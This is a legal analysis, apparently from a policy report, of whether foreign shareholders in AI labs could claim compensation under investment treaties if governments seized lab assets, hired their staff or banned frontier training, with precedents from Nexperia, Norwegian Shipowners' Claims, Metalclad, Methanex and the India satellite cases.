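Governments have sometimes expropriated companies by removing the people who ran them. In *Biwater Gauff v. Tanzania* (2008), officials occupied a water company's premises, deported its senior managers and put a state company in charge. The tribunal found expropriation but awarded no damages, because the business was already failing and the investor's shares were worthless. That reason for denying damages would not apply to a successful lab, whose shares would have value.

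The dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker, is probably the closest recent parallel to a takeover of a lab's management. Nexperia makes inexpensive chips that European carmakers use in large numbers. Wingtech, a Chinese technology group, bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

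On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, an emergency law from 1952. The government feared that Wingtech would move production and know-how to China. Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold* explains that the order let the state block or reverse any decision that might harm Nexperia, its future as a European company or Europe's supply chain. The order did not transfer any shares or replace any managers.

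A court went further the following week, after Nexperia's non-Chinese executives applied to the Enterprise Chamber, which handles company disputes at the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. In rulings on 7, 8 and 13 October, the court suspended Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, as Nexperia's chief executive. It also placed almost all the voting rights on Wingtech's shares under independent administration, though Wingtech remained the legal owner of the shares. The court had found "well-founded reasons to doubt" that Nexperia was under proper management (Reuters, *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight*, 2026).

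The government suspended its order on 19 November 2025, after China gave assurances that it would lift the export restrictions it had imposed in response. The court's measures stayed in force.

Wingtech had already taken the first steps towards a treaty claim. It served formal notice on two Dutch ministries on 15 October 2025 and is seeking up to $8 billion, according to *Wingtech pursues international arbitration against Dutch state over Nexperia seizure* (Sterling, 2026). That is about 24 times Nexperia's 2024 profit of $331 million. The notice started a six-month period for settlement talks, which ended in April 2026.

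Wingtech has apparently not filed for arbitration. A notice of dispute only tells the government that a claim may follow, and the case starts when the investor files a request with ICSID. In May 2026 Techzine reported that Wingtech was still preparing its claim, which by then exceeded $8 billion. News reports on the dispute up to mid-November mention no formal request.

Wolters Kluwer doubts that the Dutch order amounted to expropriation by itself. The order let the government overrule Wingtech, and using that power to stop a major relocation, for instance, might have deprived Wingtech of control. But the government had not blocked or reversed any decision, so the loss of control was still hypothetical. Wolters Kluwer is not persuaded by the minister's argument that ordinary production could continue, since an owner can lose control of a factory that runs normally.

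Proving that the government caused Wingtech's losses is another problem. Onno Hennis, a lawyer whom Techzine cites, points out that the court intervened almost immediately after the government did, so the Netherlands can argue that the court's measures caused most of the losses. But a country's courts are part of the state under international law, and investors have sometimes challenged court rulings as expropriation, so Wingtech could challenge the court's measures too. Those measures are harder to challenge because Nexperia's own executives asked for them and the court justified them under company law.

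Wingtech's best reply is that it has lost control, because its founder has been removed and it can no longer use its votes. Techzine reports that Wingtech has had no access to the systems and information of Nexperia's subsidiaries outside China since September 2025. Its auditor declined to approve the 2025 accounts for that reason, and accounting rules stopped Wingtech from consolidating those subsidiaries. Accountants and arbitrators use different tests of control, but a tribunal would find it hard to ignore that evidence. These facts closely match several items on the *Sempra* list.

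The Netherlands could answer that the measures are temporary. Tribunals consider duration, but a loss need not be permanent to count as expropriation. In *Wena Hotels v. Egypt* (2000), the tribunal found expropriation after a state company had seized two hotels and held them for about a year. Wingtech's votes have been under administration for longer.

The dispute came closer to a forced loss of ownership in November 2026. On 4 November, Wingtech told the Shanghai Stock Exchange that the court-appointed officials wanted to restructure Nexperia. Under their preferred plan, called "Two Circles", Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies, while outside investors would take control of everything else and leave Wingtech with a minority stake. Wingtech called this expropriation and said it was motivated by discrimination against Chinese investors. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*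 (2026) reports that the officials deny trying to expropriate Wingtech or split the company. They also say that returning control to Wingtech would put Nexperia at serious risk because of export controls in several countries.

On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber confirmed that the officials could look for investors to buy a majority or minority stake. It barred Wingtech from obstructing that search or Nexperia's ordinary business, and ordered it to withdraw two claims from a lawsuit in China. Wingtech says most breaches carry a fine of €5 million each or per day, up to €300 million in total. It says it will appeal, and argues that the ruling is only provisional and has no effect in China (Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026)). Nexperia has sued Wingtech for $2 billion, and Wingtech rejects the allegations (Global Times' *Wingtech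 rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026)).

If the officials sold a controlling stake over Wingtech's objections, its expropriation claim would become much stronger. But Wingtech might still have little to recover if the stake sold for a fair price.

A government could impose an order like the Dutch one on an AI lab, perhaps reserving a veto over large training runs, new releases or the transfer of weights abroad. On Wolters Kluwer's reasoning, foreign shareholders would probably have no expropriation claim on the day the order took effect. Their case would be stronger if officials came to run the lab through frequent use of the veto.

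In 2017, the owner of Motor Sich, a Ukrainian maker of aircraft engines, agreed to sell a majority stake to the Chinese investors behind Skyrizon. The United States opposed the sale because it would give China access to the technology. Ukraine froze the investors' shares, so they still had title but could not use the shares to take control of the company. RFE/RL's *Chinese Investors File Arbitration Case Against Ukraine Over Motor Sich Investment* reports that the investors began a $3.5 billion arbitration in December 2020, arguing that the freeze was expropriation.

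In November 2022 Ukraine took over Motor Sich under its wartime laws. This should make it easier for the investors in *Wang and others v. Ukraine* to prove that they lost the company, although Ukraine can now also cite the war in its defence. UNCTAD still listed the case as pending in December 2025, five years after it began.

The investors rely on China's 1992 treaty with Ukraine. Because it is an early Chinese treaty, the tribunal may have had to decide first whether it could rule on expropriation.

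### Contracts, weights and code

A lab's property includes its models and its contracts for computing power. The classic case on taking contracts is *Norwegian Shipowners' Claims*, which arose when ships were scarce, as advanced chips are now. Norwegian investors began ordering ships from American yards in 1915. The United States entered the First World War in April 1917, and in June Congress let the president requisition ships and shipbuilding contracts in return for just compensation. On 3 August the government-owned Emergency Fleet Corporation requisitioned 437 steel ships under construction. Fifteen of the contracts belonged to the Norwegian claimants. The ships in *Russian Volunteer Fleet* were part of the same programme.

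Norway and the United States agreed to arbitrate. The United States argued that it had taken only physical property, meaning the unfinished ships and the materials for them. In *Norwegian Shipowners' Claims* (1922), a Permanent Court of Arbitration tribunal found that the United States had also taken the contracts.

The tribunal relied on the conduct of the Fleet Corporation, which had in effect taken the buyers' place. The corporation's letter to the shipyards had expressly requisitioned the contracts, plans, specifications and payments. The corporation then told the yards to finish the ships to the original specifications, paid the remaining instalments itself, and kept the benefit of almost $2.5 million that the Norwegians or the previous contract owners had already paid. The tribunal dated the taking to 6 October 1917, when the chairman of the US Shipping Board told the Norwegian envoy,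 Fridtjof Nansen, that the United States would keep title to the ships.

The tribunal accepted that the war had justified the requisition, but found no good reason for keeping the ships after the summer of 1919. Compensation was due in either case. The United States argued that government action had made the contracts impossible to perform. That would have been a good excuse between private companies, but the tribunal held that the United States could not use its own requisition as one against Norway.

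Norway claimed $13,223,185, or about $18 million with interest. The United States accepted that it owed $2,679,220. The tribunal awarded $11,995,000, including five years' interest, which was more than four times the American figure. The awards for individual ships show how much of this was for the contracts. For each of four ships ordered from a New Jersey yard, the United States offered $22,260 and the tribunal awarded $205,000. The yard had not laid a keel for at least three of them, so the owners had lost little except their payments and contracts.

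The American arbitrator refused to attend when the tribunal announced its decision. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes complained that the award was badly reasoned and did not properly explain the sums (US State Department, *The Secretary of State to President Harding*). He still recommended paying, because a refusal would damage the country's standing and a new arbitration might find that the United States had also broken an old treaty with Norway. The United States paid about $12.24 million in February 1923 but refused to accept the award as a precedent (Auckland Star, *Commandeered Ships* (1923)). Steen, Norway's representative in Washington, replied that later tribunals would decide for themselves whether it was one (*The Norwegian Chargé (Steen) to the Secretary of State*). Dolzer lists the award among the authorities for the rule that states can expropriate contract rights, which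 later tribunals have confirmed.

Labs now reserve computing power years ahead, much as the Norwegians reserved places in shipyards. If State A took over a lab's contract with a data centre, kept the deposit and used the chips for the joint project, the facts would closely resemble those of the Norwegian case. The contract could be valuable even if nobody had yet built the data centre, because buyers without one would have to wait longer or pay more.

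A might avoid this result by leaving the contract alone and requisitioning the data centre's entire output. In *Omnia v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned all the steel a mill would produce, and a customer lost a contract to buy some of it cheaply. The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract but had not taken it, so it owed the customer nothing. But in *Brooks-Scanlon v. United States* (1924), which concerned a shipbuilding contract from the 1917 programme, the court held that the government owed compensation because it had put itself in the buyer's position.

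An international tribunal would not have to follow the American distinction, but it would face the same problem. The government gets the chips in either case, but whether it pays the customer may depend on how it documents the acquisition.

The Norwegian claimants also had an advantage over most foreign investors in AI because they owned the contracts themselves. An American lab's contracts belong to the lab, so a foreign shareholder's loss is indirect and open to the American argument about shareholders' claims. A Singaporean company with its own long-term contract for capacity in an American data centre would be in a much better position, if the contract counted as an investment.

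The award gives some support to the view that taking a lab's designs and training code can be expropriation, since the tribunal included plans and specifications in the property taken. But the tribunal did not value them separately, and the Norwegians had also lost the ships. A government that copies a model's weights leaves the lab with a working model but ends its exclusive use of the weights, and that exclusivity may be most of what makes them valuable.

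In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment and that the government can take them by disclosing them or letting others use them. The case concerned data that a pesticide maker had submitted to regulators. Because the company's expectations mattered, it had no claim for data it had submitted while the law warned that the government might use or disclose them.

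How the project used the weights would therefore matter a lot. If a government safety institute kept a copy in a secure facility for testing, the lab could still sell access to the model, and its share price might barely change. If the project used the copy to offer a free competing service, it could destroy the lab's business. An order to hand over the weights and delete every other copy would be close to an outright seizure.

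Even then, a shareholder might have to show that its shares had lost nearly all their value. Under the approach in *Electrabel*, a tribunal would look at the investment as a whole, and a lab that had lost one model might still have its staff, customers and computing contracts. A tribunal that accepted partial expropriation could treat the model's weights separately, but the lab owns them, and a fund with a 2% stake could not claim on the lab's behalf.

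### Hiring the staff

A joint project could offer the lab's researchers better jobs without taking the lab's property. Microsoft did something similar in March 2024, when it hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a startup, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence to Inflection's models. Inflection survived as a company but largely gave up competing at the frontier.

If a government hired away a lab's researchers by offering them higher salaries, the lab's shareholders would have a weak claim. A lab does not own its employees, and in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, employers generally cannot bind them with non-compete agreements. Expropriation also requires the state to use its public authority. In *Siemens v. Argentina*, the tribunal asked whether the state had gone beyond what an ordinary contracting party could do. Offering a researcher a higher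 salary would probably not meet that test, because any rich company can do the same.

The project's legal position would be weaker if it used the law to recruit researchers. A could order them to join, or cancel their confidentiality agreements by statute so that they could bring the lab's methods with them. Cancelling the agreements would resemble a compulsory transfer of code, since the researchers know many of the lab's trade secrets. Without such a statute, the lab could still go to court to protect those secrets.

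Ordinary recruitment could also become evidence of a taking because of its timing. The American model treaty applies to a "series of actions" as well as to a single measure. Suppose A banned frontier training in private labs, which made their researchers' existing jobs illegal, and began hiring those researchers for its own project a month later. Even though the researchers were free to stay at the labs, the shareholders could ask the tribunal to consider the ban and the hiring together.

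## Banning private frontier development

A joint project would not have to take anything from the labs. State A could let the shareholders keep their shares and the lab keep its staff and computers, but forbid the training runs that investors were paying for. Whether A owed Fund B and Fund D compensation would then depend largely on whether a tribunal classified the ban as expropriation or regulation.

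*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) gives more detail on the ban in the MAGIC plan. The cap of 10²⁴ operations is roughly the computing needed to train the original ChatGPT. Labs would need approval from MAGIC, or from a regulator it had certified, to train models between that cap and a lower "danger threshold". Smaller models would be exempt. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, probably needed about twenty times as much computing as the cap allows, so no lab could legally train a replacement for its current models. MacAskill's much higher ceiling would cost investors less at first, but the cost would rise as training runs grew.

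### Effect, proportionality and police powers

Tribunals disagree about how to tell a ban that expropriates from one that merely regulates. Some look only at what the investor lost, while others also consider why the state acted.

*Metalclad Corporation v. The United Mexican States* (ICSID, 2000) is the best-known example of the effect test. Metalclad, an American company, bought a site in the state of San Luis Potosí to build a hazardous-waste landfill. According to the award, the site had federal and state permits. Metalclad built openly for about five months, until the municipality stopped the work in October 1994 because the company had no municipal permit. The municipality later refused to grant one. In 1997 the state governor created a nature reserve for cacti that included the site.

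The ICSID tribunal found that Mexico had expropriated the landfill by tolerating the municipality's conduct, and that the governor's decree would have been expropriation by itself. It defined expropriation to include "covert or incidental interference with the use of property" that removes a significant part of the property's expected benefit, even if the state does not obviously benefit. The tribunal did not consider the governor's motives, because the decree permanently barred the landfill. IISD's *Metalclad v. Mexico* (2018), a summary from a sustainable-development institute, puts the damages at $16.5 million, roughly what Metalclad had spent.

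A Canadian court later called this definition extremely broad and set aside the finding about the permit. But it upheld the finding about the decree, which concerned a permanent ban. Under this definition, a ban on frontier training that destroyed a lab's value would be expropriation, however good the reasons for it.

*Tecmed v. Mexico* (2003) also concerned a hazardous-waste landfill, which a Spanish company ran near Hermosillo on a permit it had to renew every year. In November 1998 the environmental agency refused to renew the permit and ordered the site to close. The ICSID tribunal first asked whether Mexico had permanently destroyed the investment's economic value, and found that it had. The company could still fill the space its permit already covered, but its long-term business was over.

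The tribunal then looked for a "reasonable relationship of proportionality" between the burden on the investor and the state's aim. It noted that foreigners cannot vote for the officials who regulate them. Mexico lost at this stage, as IISD's *Tecmed v. Mexico* (2011) explains, because the company's permit breaches were minor and Mexican authorities had said that the landfill did not endanger public health. Local people had protested, mostly because the landfill was so close to the city, but the tribunal saw no emergency.

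A government that banned frontier training because it feared a catastrophe would start with a much stronger legal case, but it would still have to explain any earlier statements by its officials that the labs' models were safe.

The police powers doctrine favours states more than either of these tests does. *Methanex v. United States* (2005) arose after California banned MTBE, a petrol additive that was polluting its groundwater. Methanex, a Canadian company that made one of the ingredients, claimed about $970 million. It argued that the governor had banned MTBE as a favour to Archer Daniels Midland, which made the rival additive ethanol and had donated to his campaign. The tribunal found that independent scientific work supported the ban and saw no evidence of a corrupt bargain.

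The tribunal in *Methanex v. United States* stated that a non-discriminatory regulation for a public purpose, adopted with due process, is not expropriation unless the government had given the investor "specific commitments" that it would not regulate in that way (quoted in IISD, 2011). The tribunal did not strictly need this rule to dismiss the case, because it had also decided that it lacked jurisdiction, but later tribunals have relied on the rule.

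Under Bostrom's plan, governments promise foreign investors that they will not nationalise the labs. Because of the exception for commitments, such a promise could also make a later ban harder to defend, depending on its wording. A politician's general enthusiasm for AI investment would not have that effect.

In *Saluka v. Czech Republic* (2006), the tribunal found no expropriation even though the investor lost its entire investment. Saluka, a Dutch company in the Japanese Nomura group, held about 46% of IPB, a large Czech bank. In June 2000, when IPB was in serious difficulty, the Czech central bank put it into forced administration. Three days later the administrator sold IPB's business to a rival, CSOB, with a state guarantee. The tribunal decided that the central bank had acted within its normal regulatory powers, though it admitted that international law has no precise list of the regulations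 that fall within such powers.

Uruguay won a similar argument in *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2016). It had required health warnings on 80% of the front and back of cigarette packs and allowed only one variety of each brand, which made Philip Morris withdraw seven of its thirteen varieties. The tribunal held that the company's remaining business was still valuable, and that the rules were in any case a valid use of police powers. The tribunal considered whether the rules were proportionate, and accepted that Uruguay could rely on international evidence about smoking without doing its own studies.

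The police powers and proportionality tests therefore overlap in practice. Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi (2026), in *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration*, expect proportionality to become an important point of dispute in claims by technology companies. Of the three cases that states won, *Saluka* is the closest to a ban that destroys a lab's business, because Philip Morris and Methanex both kept a working business. But unlike a successful lab, IPB was already in trouble before the regulator intervened.

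### What newer treaties changed

After claims such as Metalclad's, the United States added an annex on expropriation to its model treaty in 2004 and kept it in the 2012 version. The annex's factors (economic impact, reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action) come from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), a US Supreme Court case about a proposed office tower above Grand Central Terminal.

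Under the annex's presumption in favour of regulation, non-discriminatory measures do not amount to indirect expropriation, "except in rare circumstances", if the state designed and applied them to protect public welfare, such as health or safety. The word "applied" matters for a joint project because a tribunal could consider how the ban worked in practice as well as its stated purpose.

The US agreement with Singapore includes the same presumption, in a 2003 exchange of letters, so GIC and Temasek would have to overcome it. The wording of the Korean agreement is slightly better for Samsung and SK hynix. Its example of a rare circumstance is a measure that is extremely severe or disproportionate in light of its purpose or effect. A tribunal may also consider whether the investor has borne a "special sacrifice" greater than it should be expected to bear for the public interest. Under a note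 to the annex, investors can more reasonably expect stable rules in a lightly regulated industry, as AI was when most of them bought their shares.

Other newer treaties go further in protecting states. Under the 2016 agreement between Canada and the European Union, a public-welfare measure is indirect expropriation only if its impact is so severe that it appears manifestly excessive. India's model treaty of the same period has no such exception for severe measures. Older treaties, such as Britain's 1975 treaty with Singapore, contain no such guidance, and the choice of test may depend on the arbitrators.

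### The argument for paying nothing

If State A banned frontier training and refused to compensate anyone, it would argue that advanced AI could kill a very large number of people, that the ban applies to everyone, and that it adopted the ban in good faith to reduce the danger. It would add that nobody has acquired the labs' property and that the shareholders have lost only the chance to profit from something too dangerous to allow.

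A tribunal would probably accept that the danger is real. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Lightfoot and colleagues think investors would be unlikely to win against restrictions on technology that threatens people's lives, even where the risks need more investigation.

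Investors could more easily attack the link between the danger and the threshold. The amount of computing used in training is only a rough measure of what a model can do, and better algorithms let smaller training runs produce equally capable models. A fixed cap may therefore miss some dangerous models and forbid some harmless ones. Judging by *Philip Morris v. Uruguay*, though, a tribunal would not expect the threshold to match the danger exactly.

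A compute threshold formally applies to every company, but only a few can afford to cross it. Any rule about a rare and expensive activity affects few people, so this objection is weak by itself. It is stronger if A exempts some companies or sets the threshold just above what a favoured lab needs. Korean investors could then argue that they had made a special sacrifice.

It is harder to defend A's good faith, and the claim that nobody gained from the ban, if the project later does the forbidden work itself. California did not make MTBE after banning it, but under Miotti's proposal MAGIC could build powerful systems once its researchers and world leaders had strong evidence that this was safe.

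A's best answer is MacAskill's argument that a single project could pause more easily than competing companies. Governments have created monopolies over dangerous technologies before. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government ownership of all fissionable material in the country, and nobody seriously doubts that security was a real reason for it. But the Act also promised just compensation to private owners of that material and to holders of the atomic weapons patents it revoked. A government may therefore have to compensate owners even when it has a genuine security reason for creating a monopoly.

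Whether anyone gained the labs' property depends on what the project uses. International law gives little protection to a business opportunity. In *Oscar Chinn* (1934), Belgium had ordered a river-transport company it partly owned in the Congo to cut its prices drastically, and had promised to cover the losses. Chinn, a British competitor, went out of business. The Permanent Court of International Justice held, by six votes to five, that Belgium had not taken his property, because favourable business conditions and customers' goodwill can always disappear.

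If the project trained its own models and won the labs' former customers, A could rely on the Chinn decision, though Belgium, unlike A, had not banned the competing business. A's case would be weaker if the project took over the labs' weights or reserved computing power, because A would then have put itself in the owner's place, as the United States did with the Norwegian ships. Hiring the labs' researchers soon after the ban would be further evidence that A had transferred a business to itself rather than ended it.

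A contract with one favoured lab would make A's position even more awkward, because that lab's shareholders would gain at the expense of its rivals' shareholders. A could cite *Saluka*, where the tribunal found no expropriation even though the regulator's action gave IPB's business to a competitor.

A's defense would depend largely on how it chose the winner. An open competition with published security criteria would be fairly easy to defend. A private deal with a politically connected company would look like the bargain that Methanex alleged but couldn't prove. As IISD explains, the *Methanex* tribunal was willing to infer corruption by "connecting the dots" between proven facts, since direct evidence is rare.

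A ban followed by a public monopoly would probably still count as regulation if the public project bought or built what it needed. If the project used the labs' own chips and weights without paying for them, and gave the work to one of their competitors without a fair selection process, a tribunal seems more likely than not to find expropriation.

### A duty to regulate

A government might argue that international law required it to ban dangerous training. Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious or irreversible harm. Druzin and colleagues argue that this is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction.

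If a tribunal accepted this, investors would find it harder to call the ban arbitrary or unforeseeable. But lawyers still debate the legal status of the precautionary principle, and a duty to regulate does not necessarily require this particular ban.

The duty to protect life also would not determine who should bear the cost. In *Suez v. Argentina* (2010), Argentina argued that it had to protect its people's right to water during an economic crisis. The tribunal saw no conflict between Argentina's human rights and investment treaty obligations, and said it had to respect both. A could similarly protect the right to life and pay the shareholders.

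The *Tecmed* tribunal supported compensation with a passage from *Santa Elena v. Costa Rica* (2000), which said that a state must pay for an environmental expropriation "no matter how laudable" it is. This precedent is weaker than it looks because Costa Rica had openly expropriated land for a national park, and the parties disagreed only about the price. The case therefore does not help decide whether a ban is an expropriation.

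### How much a ban would take away

Suppose the lab in the worked example earns $40 billion a year in profit from its existing models and may keep selling them. The models' value depends on how quickly customers abandon them. If annual profit starts at *P* and falls by a fraction *d* each year, total future profit is *P/d*, ignoring interest.

A ban that also stops the lab's competitors from training better models would protect the value of its existing models. If profits then fell by only 10% a year, they would be worth $400 billion. The lab would lose a fifth of its $500 billion value, and Fund D's stake would fall from $10 billion to $8 billion, so an expropriation claim would very probably fail.

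Suppose instead that the joint project sells much better models, and the lab's profits halve every year. The lab's models would then be worth $80 billion and Fund D's stake $1.6 billion, a loss of 84%. The training ban is the same in both cases, but competition from the project turns a moderate loss into one that a tribunal might well call substantial. Fund D could also point out that Mexico lost *Tecmed* even though it had allowed the landfill's remaining space to be used up.

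Some labs have almost no existing business. In April 2025 investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a startup that had not released a product, at $32 billion. A permanent ban would leave such a company with its cash, its chips and some expertise, so its shareholders could easily prove a near-total loss. They would have difficulty proving reasonable expectations, because they had invested in building a technology that many of its own developers consider extremely dangerous and could hardly be surprised that a government might stop them.

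A temporary ban is much less likely to be expropriation. In *S.D. Myers v. Canada* (2000), Canada closed its border to exports of toxic PCB waste for more than a year, which prevented an American company from treating the waste in Ohio. The tribunal held that this delayed the company's opportunity but was not expropriation. Lightfoot and colleagues similarly doubt that Sri Lanka's week-long block on social media in 2019 would qualify as expropriation, but think that a prolonged block with no apparent public purpose might.

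Even a one-year pause could bankrupt a lab that owed large payments on its data centres, and the lab's models might be obsolete by the end. A tribunal would also be suspicious of a six-month ban that the government kept renewing.

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to withdraw both models from every customer to comply. Its other models stayed available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. The department lifted it on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day (Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S.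 government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026)).

Anthropic's foreign shareholders would have no realistic expropriation claim over this order. It lasted less than three weeks and affected only part of the business, and the company's valuation rose by more than half between May and its stock market listing in November.

The way the government acted is easier to criticise. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, and found that other companies' models could do the same things without a jailbreak. The government can partly answer this complaint. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls after reviewing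 the national security concerns. If the order had stayed in force for years, shareholders would have had a serious complaint about how it was made, whether or not it was expropriation.

### Fair and equitable treatment

Fair and equitable treatment clauses cover this kind of complaint. According to Lightfoot and colleagues, they appear in almost 95% of investment treaties. They prohibit arbitrary or discriminatory conduct, denial of due process, and the frustration of legitimate expectations that a state has created. An investor doesn't have to show that it lost nearly everything, so Fund D could bring a claim over the fall from $10 billion to $8 billion if A had treated it unfairly.

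Saluka won on this ground after losing on expropriation. IPB, like the other large Czech banks, had suffered from bad loans. The government gave the others financial help but refused it to IPB until CSOB took over the business. The tribunal found this discriminatory. A joint project could repeat the mistake if it helped one lab adapt to the ban but left a similar lab to fail.

In a comparable case, Colombia banned mining in the páramos, high-altitude wetlands that supply much of the country's drinking water, and Eco Oro, a Canadian company, lost most of its gold project. In *Eco Oro v. Colombia* (2021), a majority of the tribunal held that the ban was a legitimate use of police powers and not expropriation. But a different majority found that Colombia had treated the company unfairly, because officials had made inconsistent decisions for years about where the protected area began. Eco Oro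 claimed nearly $700 million, but in 2024 the tribunal awarded it nothing because it had not proved its loss.

How far fair and equitable treatment protects investors depends heavily on the treaty's wording. In some treaties it is an independent standard, and tribunals such as the one in *Tecmed* have read it to require governments to act consistently and transparently. American agreements limit it to the minimum standard of treatment under customary international law. Lightfoot and colleagues, discussing a threatened claim by American investors in the online retailer Coupang, point out that the agreement with Korea has this limit. The same limit would apply to Samsung and SK hynix if they sued the United States.

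*Glamis Gold v. United States* (2009) shows how hard it can be to prove a breach of the minimum standard. California had required mining companies to refill open-pit mines after use, partly to protect sites sacred to Native Americans, and this made a Canadian company's planned gold mine much less profitable. The tribunal held that a breach would require egregious and shocking conduct, such as a complete lack of due process or a blatant lack of reasons, and dismissed the claim. Some later tribunals have been less strict.

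A government could greatly reduce the risk of losing such a claim by passing a statute, publishing its evidence, and letting labs comment before the ban and appeal afterwards. Investors in Anthropic would have little ground to object to a ban in principle, because Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process. A sudden, unexplained order would give them a better case, especially if it were permanent.

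### National treatment

Most treaties also require national treatment, meaning that the host state must treat foreign investors no less favourably than its own investors "in like circumstances". In *S.D. Myers*, Canada had closed the border mainly to protect Canadian waste companies from American competition. The tribunal rejected the expropriation claim but held that Canada had breached this obligation. United Group, a Dutch-registered broadband provider, has similarly alleged that the Serbian authorities favoured a local competitor.

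This promise may be of little use to foreign shareholders in American labs. If A bans all private frontier training, Samsung's Anthropic shares lose the same proportion of their value as an American pension fund's. The June 2026 order treated foreigners worse as users and employees, but it did not distinguish between foreign and American shareholders.

A contract with one favoured lab would make the comparison less clear. If OpenAI won the contract and Anthropic's business collapsed, Samsung might compare itself with OpenAI's American shareholders, who had invested in a direct competitor. The *S.D. Myers* tribunal would have had some sympathy for that argument, because it treated competing businesses as being in like circumstances. The *Methanex* tribunal, however, compared the Canadian company only with American methanol producers, which the same ban had also harmed. On that approach, Samsung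 would be compared with Anthropic's American shareholders and would lose, because they would have been treated the same way.

If A compensated only shareholders from countries in the project, Fund D could instead claim under its treaty's most-favoured-nation clause that A had treated Fund B better. A would then need a reason other than politics for the difference.

American agreements usually exclude government procurement from both of these promises. In *Mesa Power v. Canada* (2016), a similar exclusion in NAFTA defeated much of an American wind-power company's claim over how Ontario awarded electricity contracts. State A could therefore argue that choosing a lab to build the project's models was procurement, so the losing labs' shareholders could not challenge the choice as discrimination. The exclusion would not protect the ban on private training, or block a shareholder's claim that A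 had acted unfairly or expropriated its investment.

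## National security and emergency as defences

Even if a tribunal found that State A had expropriated Fund D's shares or treated the fund unfairly, A could argue that it had acted to protect its security. A state uses the police powers doctrine to deny that it expropriated anything, but a security defence can excuse even an open seizure.

States can raise three defences based on national security or emergency. An ordinary essential security clause exempts certain measures from the treaty's obligations, and a tribunal decides whether the state's measure qualifies. A self-judging clause leaves most of that decision to the state. The defence of necessity under customary international law does not require a treaty clause, but the state has to meet strict conditions. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set these out in Article 25 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility.

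| Defence | Example | Key words | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clause, loose link to security | India–Mauritius treaty | "directed to the protection of its essential security interests" | Tribunal, with great deference |
| Ordinary clause, close link to security | India–Germany treaty | "to the extent necessary" | Tribunal, with some deference |
| Self-judging clause | US–Colombia trade agreement | "that it considers necessary" | The state, if it acts in good faith |
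| Customary necessity | Article 25 | "the only way" | Tribunal, applying strict conditions |

Only a minority of BITs contain a security clause, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Turning up the Heat on Tech Investors*. The 2001 treaty between China and the Netherlands has none. If Wingtech takes its claim over Nexperia to arbitration, the Dutch government can still argue that it was protecting Europe's chip supply, but only to show that it had regulated legitimately and fairly or to prove necessity.

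### The two India satellite cases

In January 2005 Devas, an Indian company with foreign shareholders, agreed to lease capacity on two satellites from Antrix, the commercial arm of India's space agency. The lease covered 70 MHz of the S-band, radio frequencies useful for mobile broadcasting and communications. In February 2011 the Cabinet Committee on Security, chaired by the prime minister, cancelled the deal. The committee cited the needs of defence and paramilitary forces, railways and other public utilities, as well as "societal needs".

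Devas's Mauritian shareholders brought a claim under India's treaty with Mauritius, and Deutsche Telekom, another shareholder, brought one under India's treaty with Germany. India pleaded essential security in both cases, with different results.

The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award on Jurisdiction and Merits* in *Devas v. India* (2016) relies heavily on the loose wording of the Mauritian treaty. India had to show only that cancelling the lease was directed at protecting an essential security interest, not that it was necessary. The tribunal added that an investor who challenges a security decision has a heavy burden of proof and would need to show something like bad faith or a lack of authority.

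India's motives were mixed. In 2010 newspapers had suggested that Devas got the spectrum improperly, and the tribunal thought fear of a scandal probably explained the rush to cancel. It did not reject the defence for that reason, because governments often act from several motives, some of them political. It looked instead at the committee's stated purposes. Military and paramilitary needs qualified as essential security interests, but train tracking, remote education and rural communications did not.

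The majority then estimated how much of the spectrum India could justify taking for security. The armed forces had asked for 107.5 MHz in stages up to 2022, which was more than Devas had leased. But India had not allocated them any specific part of the spectrum, and the majority noted that governments rarely give their armed forces everything they request. It decided that the security share would not exceed 60%, but the award contains no calculation for that figure, and 40% or 80% might have been just as reasonable.

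India therefore owed compensation only for the other 40%. One arbitrator, David Haigh, dissented. He thought India's only settled aim had been to end the contract as cheaply as possible, so nobody could say how much of the spectrum served security (IISD, *PCA tribunal holds India liable for unlawful expropriation and FET breach*, 2018). The UK Court of Appeal refused to enforce the investors' awards (Bar and Bench, *UK Court of Appeal rejects Devas investors’ plea*).

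In *Deutsche Telekom v. India* (2017), the tribunal rejected the security defence completely. India's treaty with Germany allowed restrictions only "to the extent necessary", so the tribunal asked whether India had aimed the measure mainly at essential security, whether security objectively required it, and whether India had reasonable alternatives. The tribunal accepted that India deserved some deference and did not require proof that cancellation was the only option.

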